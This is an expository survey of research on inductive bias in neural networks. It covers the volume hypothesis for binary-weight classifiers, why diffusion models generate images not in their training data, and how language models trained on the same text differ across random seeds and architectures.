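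*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tried to reconcile these results. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while the paper described Yang and colleagues' training sets as large. It therefore examined the range in between, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images spread evenly over the ten classes of MNIST or of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The three convolutional networks were a base model with 75,958 weights, a version with an extra layer (76,282 weights) and a version with a wider layer (151,862 weights). Each weight could only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite.

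The researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, because guess and check would be hopeless at these sizes.

1. Start with the same estimate for every combination.
2. Flip a few weights at random and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change if the new combination has an equal or lower estimate than the current one. If its estimate is higher, accept only sometimes, and less often the higher it is.
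4. Raise the estimate for the combination where the search now stands, which discourages it from returning there.
5. Once the search has visited all the combinations about equally often, make the increases smaller and repeat.

The search therefore spends as much time on rare networks as on common ones, and its accumulated estimates show how rare each kind is. The longest run took 645 hours. The first number in each cell of the table is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example. A network drawn at random from these would almost certainly have that accuracy. The second number is the average test accuracy after gradient descent on the whole training set, using Adam and a method adapted to two-valued weights.

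| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
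| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

Even with 30 examples, a random draw is right about three times as often as guessing, so the architecture supplies a useful bias. Gradient descent adds 21 to 30 percentage points of accuracy with 30 examples, and 5 to 14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as the amount of data grows.

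The evidence for this is only suggestive. The gap shrank in every case between 30 and 300 examples, but it never closed, and between 300 and 600 it grew for the deeper network on MNIST. Some shrinkage is also expected as both accuracies rise towards 100%. With 30 MNIST examples, a random draw of the base network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

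Size may not fully explain the conflict either, because some of the tasks that Yang and colleagues studied had only 40 data points or 250 images. Another difference is that Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues accepted any network that classified the training examples correctly. Chiang and colleagues had found that, among networks that classify the training set perfectly, those with lower loss generalise better. Requiring a low loss may therefore introduce some of the preference that would otherwise come from the optimiser.

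### When random guessing provably fails

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the volume hypothesis is false for some networks and true for others. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which the learner reconstructs a hidden table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments, the hidden table had 25 entries and rank one, which means that each entry was a number for its row times a number for its column, as in a multiplication table. The learner saw 15 sums. Its own table was the product of several matrices of weights, one for each layer.

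As the layers get wider, guess and check gets worse, until fitting the known sums no longer helps it predict unseen ones. Each entry of the learner's table adds up contributions from all the units in a layer. With enough units and random weights, the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so the 15 known sums carry no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small starting weights still recovers the table, so good generalisation depends on the optimiser in this setting.

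Guess and check generalises better as the number of layers grows. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others, so the result is almost rank one. Random deep networks therefore already tend to produce the kind of table that the learner has to recover, and the probability that a random fit generalises badly falls at least as fast as one over the number of layers.

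The two theorems have narrow conditions. The width theorem covers linear units and symmetrical activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLU. The depth theorem covers only linear units and hidden tables of rank one, so it shows that depth helps when the hidden table happens to match the bias. The formal guarantee for gradient descent that Alexander and colleagues cite covers two-layer linear networks and requires starting weights that shrink rapidly as the network widens.

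### Why a random fit can be a good one

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a guarantee for ReLU networks of any depth. Their learner picks uniformly among all the weights, within some fixed range, that fit the training data to a chosen precision. If a small network can compute the correct answers, this learner's error rate on new inputs is, with high probability, at most about

w × d × W × D / n,

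leaving out constants and logarithms. Here w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large network that the learner uses, and n is the number of training examples. The learner doesn't know that the small network exists and makes no attempt to find it.

The proof compares the volume of good solutions with the volume of bad ones.

1. Copy the small network into a corner of the large one, padding it with extra layers where necessary.
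2. Switch off the spare units. If their offsets are negative enough and the weights from the copied units are close to zero, ReLU makes their output exactly zero.
3. The weights leading out of the spare units now multiply zero, so they can take any value. Only about wWD of the large network's roughly W²D weights still matter.
4. Let each of those weights vary slightly, within a fraction 1/q of its range. The network still computes nearly the same function, so good solutions fill at least a fraction q^(−wWD) of the whole space.
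5. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn). On average, bad solutions therefore fill no more than this fraction of the space.
6. The good solutions outweigh the bad ones once tn is larger than wWD × ln q.

The last two steps resemble the calculation for finite hypothesis classes, but they use the share of the space that good solutions fill instead of the number of rules. The factor d in the formula comes from ln q. It appears because small changes to the weights can build up from layer to layer, so a deeper small network may tolerate less variation in its weights.

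Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues had already used this kind of argument in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), for weights restricted to certain fixed values. With continuous weights, exact copies of the small network have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to let the weights vary. They also allow for wrong labels. If m of the n labels are wrong, the bound becomes roughly W(wD + m)d/n, even though the learner has to fit them too.

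The theorem shows that architecture alone can produce a preference for functions that small networks can compute, but its bounds are far from practical. If the large network has 20 layers of 1,000 units and the small one has 3 layers of 10, only about 200,000 of some 20 million weights matter. With one input, inputs and weights between −1 and 1, and a precision of 0.1, Madhow and Wang's limit on ln q is about 57. The bound is then uninformative below roughly 11 million examples, even before including a further constant. It is weaker still if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, because the guaranteed error is then at least about W times that share. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is uninformative unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

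The theorem is compatible with the failure that Alexander and colleagues proved, because they kept the number of examples fixed while making the network ever wider, and in that case Madhow and Wang's bound grows until it guarantees nothing. The proof also depends on being able to switch off spare units completely, which is possible with ReLU units but not with linear or tanh units. The theorem doesn't rule out that gradient descent does better than a random choice, as it did in most of the experiments.

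### Why the contributions are hard to separate

The architecture determines which functions are available and how much of the weight space each function fills. The optimiser determines which weights training reaches among those that fit the data, and the starting weights determine whatever the data and the optimiser leave unchanged. These effects aren't additive, so the bias can't be divided into a percentage from each source.

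In Peleg and Hein's experiment with the digits 0 and 7, replacing guess and check with stochastic gradient descent gained 0.8 percentage points with the large starting weights and 13.5 with the standard ones. Both figures correctly measure the optimiser's contribution. Likewise, switching from the large starting weights to the standard ones gained 12.7 points with stochastic gradient descent and nothing with guess and check.

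Guess and check removes the optimiser but doesn't isolate the architecture, because the networks it finds also depend on the distribution the weights are drawn from and on what counts as fitting the data. Pakman and colleagues add that how well a network generalises depends on the test data as well as the weights. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of random networks' bias towards simple functions rather than as an independent explanation.

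The optimiser's bias also depends on the architecture. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero tends towards short weight vectors, but the architecture determines which functions have them. In the two-weight model, multiplying one input by 10 changed the output on (2, −1) from 0 to −2.47, although the optimiser, the starting weights and the set of expressible functions stayed the same. Conversely, Adam with separate weights and gradient descent with a shared weight both gave 1.67, so someone who saw only the trained models couldn't tell whether the optimiser or the architecture produced that output.

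We can still measure the effect of changing one part while keeping the others fixed. For example, Inception did much better than the fully connected networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, which shows that architecture can matter a great deal under ordinary training. But an architecture's effect is always measured with a particular optimiser and initialisation, and may be different with others. The starting weights could also matter more than these experiments suggest, because engineers often begin with weights already trained on other data.

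## Why do image generators make pictures that are not in their training data?

Image generators make new pictures because they never fully meet their training objective. Most are diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into an image step by step. A diffusion model that met its objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images. To explain why real networks miss that solution but still produce coherent pictures, researchers have pointed to the architecture, the optimiser and the statistics of photographs. The evidence favours a combination of all three, in which the data determine more than the first theories held.

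### Learning to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, engineers repeat four steps.

1. Take a training image and choose a noise level, σ.
2. Add a random number to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. Give the noisy image to the network, which outputs a guess at the clean one.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between the guess and the original.

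At high noise levels, many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The guess with the lowest average squared error is the average of those images, weighted by how likely each is to be the original. An average of many faces is blurry, so a diffusion model needs many steps to produce a picture. It starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, moves a small part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats this at a slightly lower noise level.

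Each move follows the score function, which gives the direction of change that makes a noisy image more probable fastest. If y is the noisy image and D(y) is the best guess at the clean one, the score is

(D(y) − y) / σ².

Learning to remove noise therefore amounts to learning the score. The scores at all noise levels together determine which images the model generates and how often.

### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

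Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain what happens when a network learns the score perfectly. If the training set contains the images x₁ to x_N, only these could have produced a noisy training image, so the best guess is a weighted average of them:

D(y) = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, with each wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

Suppose each image is a single pixel and the training set contains one black image (0) and one white image (1). A noisy pixel of 0.6 is slightly closer to white. At σ = 1 the best guess is 0.52, a grey close to the average of the two images. At σ = 0.2 it is 0.92, and at σ = 0.1 it is 0.99995. Each step towards white increases white's weight, so the next guess is closer to white. The process ends at one of the two training images.

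This happens sooner in images with more pixels, because small differences add up. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If one training image's squared distance from the noisy image is smaller than another's by an average of 0.01 per number, it gets about 4.7 million times the weight, even at σ = 1.

A classifier can fit every training label and still label new photographs in many different ways. In a diffusion model, however, the denoiser's training objective in theory determines the best output for every possible input, because Gaussian noise can turn any training image into any noisy image, however rarely. Marion and Wu (2026) therefore argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that memorisation and generalisation, which can coexist in a classifier, are incompatible in a diffusion model. To generalise, a diffusion model needs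 an inductive bias that leads it to a function that fits the training data less well than the best one.

In practice, training covers only a small part of the possible noisy inputs. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, added a little noise to test photographs from CIFAR-10. The resulting images were far from any noisy training image. The perfect denoiser replaced each one with the nearest training photograph. A trained network kept the coarse structure of the test photograph, although it had trained on almost no examples in that region.

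### Two networks with no image in common

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested how much the particular training images matter. They shrank the celebrity photographs in the CelebA collection to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and formed two subsets with no images in common. They then trained a separate U-Net on each subset. A U-Net is a convolutional network that condenses an image in stages and then expands it again. Both networks then generated pictures from the same starting noise.

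| Images in each subset | What the two networks produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to one of their own training images, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face as each other, unlike their training images |

With 100,000 images, the networks also removed noise equally well from training faces and from new ones. The experiment gave similar results with photographs of bedrooms and with a second convolutional architecture. The two networks did not always agree. In one example, they started from the same noise, diverged about halfway through, and ended with different faces.

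The variance between networks trained on different sets of faces had almost vanished. This doesn't show that the networks had learned the true distribution of faces, because two networks with the same unsuitable bias would also agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues take the quality of the pictures as a sign that the bias suits photographs, though they caution that good-looking pictures don't guarantee it.

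The experiment supports both sides of the argument about whether a trained system is a product of its data. Replacing all 100,000 training images hardly changed the outcome, so no single image determined it. A learner with no suitable bias would have needed far more images for this, because the number needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of pixels. But both subsets came from the same collection, and networks trained on bedrooms generate bedrooms, so the outcome still depends on the source of the images.

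Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, identified part of what the two subsets share. They trained networks on separate sets of 30,000 faces and compared them with a linear denoiser, which uses only the average image and the covariance, a measure of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. These statistics were almost the same in both sets, so the two linear denoisers made nearly identical pictures, and the networks' pictures resembled them. When the researchers divided the images so that the two sets had different averages or variances, the networks agreed much less. But the deep networks differed from each other far more than the linear account predicted, so that account is incomplete.

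Agreement between networks also depends on when training stops. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale faces. The networks' pictures were most alike fairly early in training. After that, each network's pictures became more like its own training images, while its error on unseen faces was still falling. When that error reached its minimum, the networks could produce visibly different faces from the same noise, some with features of particular training images. Engineers often stop training at this minimum, so a standard check for overfitting would miss this change.

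### Disks and shuffled faces

To find out what kind of bias the networks have, Kadkhodaie and colleagues worked out which patterns in a noisy image a trained denoiser preserves and which it suppresses. The preserved patterns were waves that ran along the contours of a face and across its smooth areas. The researchers call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Because these waves might be the best patterns for photographs, and any good learner would then find them, the researchers also trained networks on images for which other patterns are better.

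One set consisted of 100,000 pictures of a disk on a plain background. The pictures differed only in the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. When there is little noise, the best denoiser preserves only the five patterns that correspond to these changes. The network preserved those five but also waves around the edge of the disk and across the background, which let some of the noise through. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise level fell.

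In another test, the researchers shuffled the pixels of 100,000 face images, using the same random rearrangement for each. An ideal denoiser would do exactly as well on these as on ordinary faces, because it could undo the rearrangement, remove the noise and then shuffle the pixels again. The trained network did much worse.

This is strong evidence that the network has a bias of its own. A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so with random starting weights it would perform the same on ordinary and shuffled faces. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first, which helps only if neighbouring pixels are related. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that convolutions produce the waves and that the ReLU units make them follow contours, but have no precise description of the functions these networks favour.

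### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli proposed a more specific theory based on two properties of convolutional networks. Locality means the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. Translation equivariance means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser with one or both of these properties.

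- With equivariance alone, the denoiser can generate only shifted copies of its training images.
- With locality alone, it can combine patches from different training images, but each patch has to stay in its original position.
- With both properties, a patch from anywhere in any training image can appear anywhere in the new one.

The formula for the last denoiser is almost the same as the formula for copying, except that it compares patches rather than whole images. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch of the noisy image with every patch in the training set, then averages the central pixels of the training patches, giving more weight to closer matches. As the noise falls, the closest match dominates each average. Distant parts of the image can match patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic.

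In the simplest example, the training set has one black image and one white image, and the patches are three pixels by three. A perfect denoiser would produce only those two images. The local denoiser can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. This allows horizontal stripes if each is at least two pixels thick. A one-pixel stripe is too thin because six of the nine pixels in the patch around each of its pixels have the other colour. The number of pictures the local denoiser can produce grows exponentially with the size of the image.

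Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory's pictures with those of trained convolutional networks, starting both from the same noise. They measured the match by r², which is 1 for a perfect match. For the best-matched architecture on each of four image collections, they report median values of about 0.94 to 0.96, and their results for individual networks range from 0.89 to 0.96. The theory needs no training, but it needs a patch size for each noise level, which they took from the trained networks. The patches started large and shrank to less than about five pixels across by the late stages.

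The theory also explains a familiar type of mistake. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the theory predicted the same errors from the same noise. Late in the process, each pixel depends only on a tiny patch of the image, so a leg can form in one place regardless of how many there are elsewhere.

Many image generators also use self-attention, which violates the assumption of locality because it lets every region of an image influence every other. On CIFAR-10, the theory matched one such network with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the denoiser that copies. The network's images often looked like the theory's mosaics reorganised into a recognisable object against a smoother background.

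A small change to a network's architecture can visibly change the images it generates, even when the training images stay the same. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, which lets the network detect where the image's edges are. When Kamb and Ganguli instead wrapped the image around, so that its left edge met its right, networks trained on the same handwritten digits produced textures with fewer recognisable digits.

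One of their results suggested that the data matter too. For faces, the U-Net's pictures matched the version of the theory with fixed patch positions better than the version in which patches can move. U-Nets can use the whole image, including its edges, to determine a pixel's position. They apparently used position for faces, where eyes and mouths are always in similar places, but not for the other collections, at least away from the edges.

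### Does locality come from the data?

Lukoianov and colleagues argue that locality comes mainly from the training images. They measured how strongly each pixel of a denoised image depends on each pixel of the noisy one. On CIFAR-10, output pixels depended on similar neighbourhoods of input pixels in a U-Net and in a diffusion transformer, which relies on attention instead of convolutions. Both patterns resembled that of the Wiener filter, the best possible linear denoiser, whose form depends only on the noise level and the statistics of the training images.

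A two-pixel example shows how a linear filter can become local without convolutions. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. When the noise variance is also 1, the best linear estimate of the first pixel gives a weight of 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbour's. When the noise variance falls to 0.01, the weights become 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would always be zero. In varied photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so. The best linear filter is therefore local, and its neighbourhood shrinks as the noise falls, as Kamb and Ganguli had observed in trained networks.

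Lukoianov and colleagues then added a letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, so that all the pixels of the W varied together however far apart they were. A U-Net trained from scratch on these images was sensitive to the whole W at low noise levels, where it would otherwise have depended mostly on nearby pixels. Networks trained on centred faces also linked distant parts of the image, such as the two eyes.

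They used the same idea to improve the patch theory, using the covariance of the training images to choose the relevant pixels instead of measuring patches in a trained network. The table compares how well several methods predicted the pictures generated by a U-Net without self-attention. One of them, from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, also combines local denoisers, but uses a trained network's sensitivity to determine the shape of its patches. The last row shows how well a second network, with the same architecture and data but different starting weights, predicted the first network's pictures.

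| Method | CIFAR-10, average r² | Faces, average r² | Handwritten digits, average r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser (copies) | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Square patches (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches from a network's sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Pixels chosen from the covariance (Lukoianov and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
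| Second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The covariance method came closest to the network in all three cases, but on CIFAR-10 and the digits the second network, which had different starting weights, came much closer. The two networks therefore shared a great deal that neither the covariance nor any of the patch methods captured. Kamb and Ganguli's theory also did much worse here than in their own tests, probably because the two groups trained different networks in different ways.

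These results are good evidence that locality is not a fixed limit of U-Nets, because the same architecture learned a non-local pattern when the data contained one. They don't show that the learner's bias is unimportant. The Wiener filter is the best linear denoiser, but the best denoiser of any kind for the edited images is still the one that copies them. We can use the covariance to predict which pixels a network will use if it relies on general correlations, but not to explain why it relies on them instead of recognising individual training images.

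The W experiment and the shuffled faces are therefore compatible. In the W experiment, changing the data changed the trained network, as it should in any useful learner. Shuffling the faces kept all the information in the data, but a convolutional network used it less well in the unfamiliar arrangement. Networks of this kind can learn distant correlations but learn nearby ones more easily, so locality is a preference bias in U-Nets. In the revised summary of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects picture quality, but hold that its main role is to capture patterns of locality already in the data. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) attributes locality and equivariance to both data and architecture.

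### How much a network must ignore

*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) extended the patch theory to architectures without built-in locality. The theory predicted the individual pictures that diffusion transformers and U-Nets with self-attention generated early in training, with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93. The match was best after 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then slowly declined. Attention can connect any two regions of an image, so this early locality can't be a hard limit on what the architecture can express.

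They also derived a condition under which a patch-based denoiser copies its training images. It memorises when a noisy patch contains enough information to identify the training image it came from, and generalises when the patch contains less. Identifying one of 100,000 images takes about 17 bits. A patch contains more information when it is larger or less noisy, so the largest patch that avoids memorisation shrinks as the noise falls. Trained networks stayed close to this limit early in training. The condition applies to any restriction on information, whether it comes from the architecture, the data or the course of training.

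*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) puts the competing patch methods into one mathematical framework. The older methods either include a pixel in a comparison or leave it out. Niedoba and colleagues instead gave each pixel a weight and tuned the weights to match a trained network's outputs. This improved all the methods they tested, and square patches gained the most. They suggest that the more flexible patches were already closer to the best choice. Because the tuning relied on a trained network's outputs, the result describes how the network behaves but doesn't show why.

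### Stopping before the copying starts

In Marion and Wu's simpler explanation, large image generators rarely copy their training images because training ends too soon. Two research groups had found in 2025 that the time a network takes to start memorising grows in proportion to the size of its training set. Marion and Wu confirmed this with U-Nets trained on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. At that rate, a network that started copying 2,000 images after one hour would need about 500 hours to start copying a million.

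The optimiser's settings matter too. The perfect denoiser usually lies at a sharp minimum, where gradient descent with large steps can't settle. In Marion and Wu's experiments, larger steps and smaller batches of training images also improved the best pictures a network made before it began to copy them. Larger networks started copying sooner, but their best pictures were better, so a simple limit on capacity doesn't explain the results.

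Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that Imagen, a large image generator that seemed to generalise well, sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly. Their own networks also drifted towards particular training images well before the usual signs of memorisation appeared. Marion and Wu consider the question of why large models don't memorise essentially solved, which is too strong if it means that these models never copy.

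Early stopping also doesn't explain the quality of the new pictures. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, the absence of copying, from fidelity, how well the pictures match the true distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity. They consider the main open question to be what a network learns before it starts to copy. They used only U-Nets, so their experiments don't measure how much the architecture contributes to this. The experiment with shuffled faces provides some evidence of its contribution.

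## Do language models trained on the same text generalise in the same way?

Language models trained on the same text usually agree on inputs similar to that text, but they can differ widely on inputs for which the text doesn't determine an answer. Kadkhodaie and colleagues changed the training images and found that their diffusion models still generated nearly the same faces. Researchers often do the reverse with language models. They keep the text fixed and change the architecture or the random seed, so if the answers differ, the text alone didn't determine them.

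### Two rules for forming a question

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. To distinguish a model's own bias from the influence of its training text, researchers need inputs for which two rules that both fit the training examples predict different outputs.

English questions are a classic case. "The bird can sing" becomes "Can the bird sing?" A learner that sees only such pairs could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front (the linear rule) or that the main clause's auxiliary does (the hierarchical rule). For "The bird that can sing has flown", the linear rule gives "Can the bird that sing has flown?", while the hierarchical rule gives "Has the bird that can sing flown?" *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) recounts Noam Chomsky's argument that all children adopt the hierarchical rule, although they hear few sentences that require it.

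When every training sentence fits both a linear rule, based on word order, and a hierarchical rule, based on grammatical structure, the learner's bias determines which rule it adopts. Earlier experiments had found that recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, clearly preferred the linear rule. "Transformers Generalize Linearly" (2021) reported the same preference in transformers.

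Even networks with the same architecture and training data sometimes generalise differently. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that trained 100 networks of each of six architectures on data consistent with two different rules. With some architectures, every network followed the same rule, but with others, some networks mostly followed one rule and some the other, although they differed only in their random seed.

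The mix of sentences in the training data also affects how models generalise. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that sentences with one clause embedded in the middle of another make models more likely to learn the hierarchical rule. When the data supported competing rules, training was unstable and different random seeds led to different outcomes.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues then looked for the same variation in BERT, a transformer that Google had already trained on a large body of ordinary English. They fine-tuned 100 copies of it. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually on a narrower task. The copies all started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

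The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The standard test used sentence pairs collected in the same way as the training set, MNLI. A second test, HANS, used pairs built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For instance, "The pilot thanked the nurse" uses only words from "The nurse thanked the pilot" but doesn't follow from it. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 copies on the standard test and on three kinds of constructed pair, where guessing would be right half the time.

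| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra noun in a phrase such as "near the pilot" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentence turned into an active one with the wrong subject | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On the standard test, pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Those scores could not be used to predict which copies would fail when subjects and objects were swapped.

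Every copy, however, got nearly all of the passive sentences wrong, so the seed made little difference there. The copies shared the same architecture, original BERT weights and training examples, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that are equally attractive to a learner with a weak inductive bias, so small accidents determine where training ends. Since the seed is part of the learner, each copy strictly had its own inductive bias, and the part that all the copies shared was weak. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study, which found that the copies that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss. The loss is higher between basins, so gradient descent tends to stay in the one it enters.

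### More seeds and larger models

Fine-tuning changes only the last stage of training. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the whole process, training nine new versions of each of five models on the same 300-billion-token collection of English documents. The models had from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each version had a different random seed, which determined its initial weights and how the documents were shuffled.

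Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was stable, apart from two runs of the largest model whose loss spiked during training. Individual answers were less stable. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's κ, fell from about 0.7 early in training and settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If answers are spread evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

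Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, offer a likely reason for this decline. They compared these models' next-token probabilities at successive points in training.

1. At first, every model gives all tokens roughly equal probability.
2. The models then become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. When they start to use the surrounding context, they quickly grow apart, although every one of them is still improving.
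4. Later, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest end up about as different as they began.

Models agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they differed more at the end of training than at the start.

Disagreement between models shrinks slowly as they get larger. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much the loss falls when models that differ only in their seeds pool their predictions. If the models all agree, the fall is zero. In four families of public models, the fall was roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ lay between about 0.14 and 0.20. Making a model ten times larger therefore removes only 27% to 37% of the disagreement, and halving it takes a model 32 to 150 times as large. They also tested one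 family on specialised material and found more disagreement on chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on web text.

They also estimate that the errors all the models share shrink faster than the disagreement. If so, differences between runs make up a growing share of the error that remains in large models. The estimate depends on an assumed value for the lowest loss any model could reach.

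On some tasks, the random seed used in training can determine whether a model succeeds or fails. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. Larger networks succeeded more often. Networks with only one layer were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were.

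The same split appeared in a real language model. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 with random weights, using 80 different seeds, and resumed training on news articles mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The version with half a billion weights learned to answer in the required format in some runs and scored close to zero in others, while the 1.5-billion-weight version learned the format every time. These runs shared most of their starting weights, so they only approximate independent training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traced similar jumps in fully retrained models to the moment when a network learns the attention pattern a task needs.

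### Why parity is hard for transformers

Some patterns are difficult for transformers whatever the random seed. The best-known example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty to parity's high average sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of digits in a string that would flip the answer if changed individually, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, because changing any digit flips the answer. For "is the first digit a 1?" it is 1, and for "are most of the digits 1s?" it grows only in proportion to the square root of n.

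The difficulty comes from how a transformer combines its inputs.

1. Attention takes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that add up to 1.
2. If the string has 100 digits and attention weights them equally, changing one digit may move the average from 0.50 to 0.51. The answer still has to change from even to odd.
3. The network therefore has to magnify tiny differences. It can do this with large weights, or with layer normalisation, which divides the numbers inside a layer by their spread and so enlarges them greatly when the spread is small.
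4. The same magnification applies to small changes in the weights. A network that computes parity therefore stops doing so when its weights move slightly.

Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long enough strings, even tiny random changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity will on average change its output substantially. The weight settings that compute parity are isolated points, surrounded by settings that compute less sensitive functions. Random weights will therefore rarely compute parity, and gradient descent has trouble finding weights that do. A network with weights very close to one of these settings may work on short strings but fail on longer ones.

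Their experiments fit this account. In one, they trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 digits and measured how much small changes to the weights affected the output. The effect grew steadily with length for parity, but was far smaller and hardly grew for three less sensitive functions. In another, they trained transformers on part of the input–output table of random functions of ten digits, and the networks filled in the rest with functions less sensitive than the true ones.

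Transformers' difficulty in learning parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s) is a preference bias rather than a restriction on what they can compute. David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but ordinary training couldn't find their solution. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and extend it to longer strings, because they can store whether the count so far is odd or even and update that with each digit. They therefore learn a general rule from the same examples that transformers fail to learn it from.

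A transformer can also avoid the problem by writing out its intermediate results. Each result then depends only on the previous one and the next digit, so no step is very sensitive. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, small changes to its weights had little effect even at a length of around 300. Their theorem covers transformers that read the whole input and give a single answer. It describes the shape of the loss, not the course of training, and does not establish whether a preference for insensitive functions helps on real text.

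### Can one design suit every task?

In 2026, Teney and colleagues tuned transformer designs to individual tasks. On some algorithmic tasks, the standard transformer's accuracy and learning speed varied enormously from seed to seed, but this variation largely disappeared with the tuned designs. This supports McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that a stronger inductive bias would make runs more consistent, at least when the bias suits the task.

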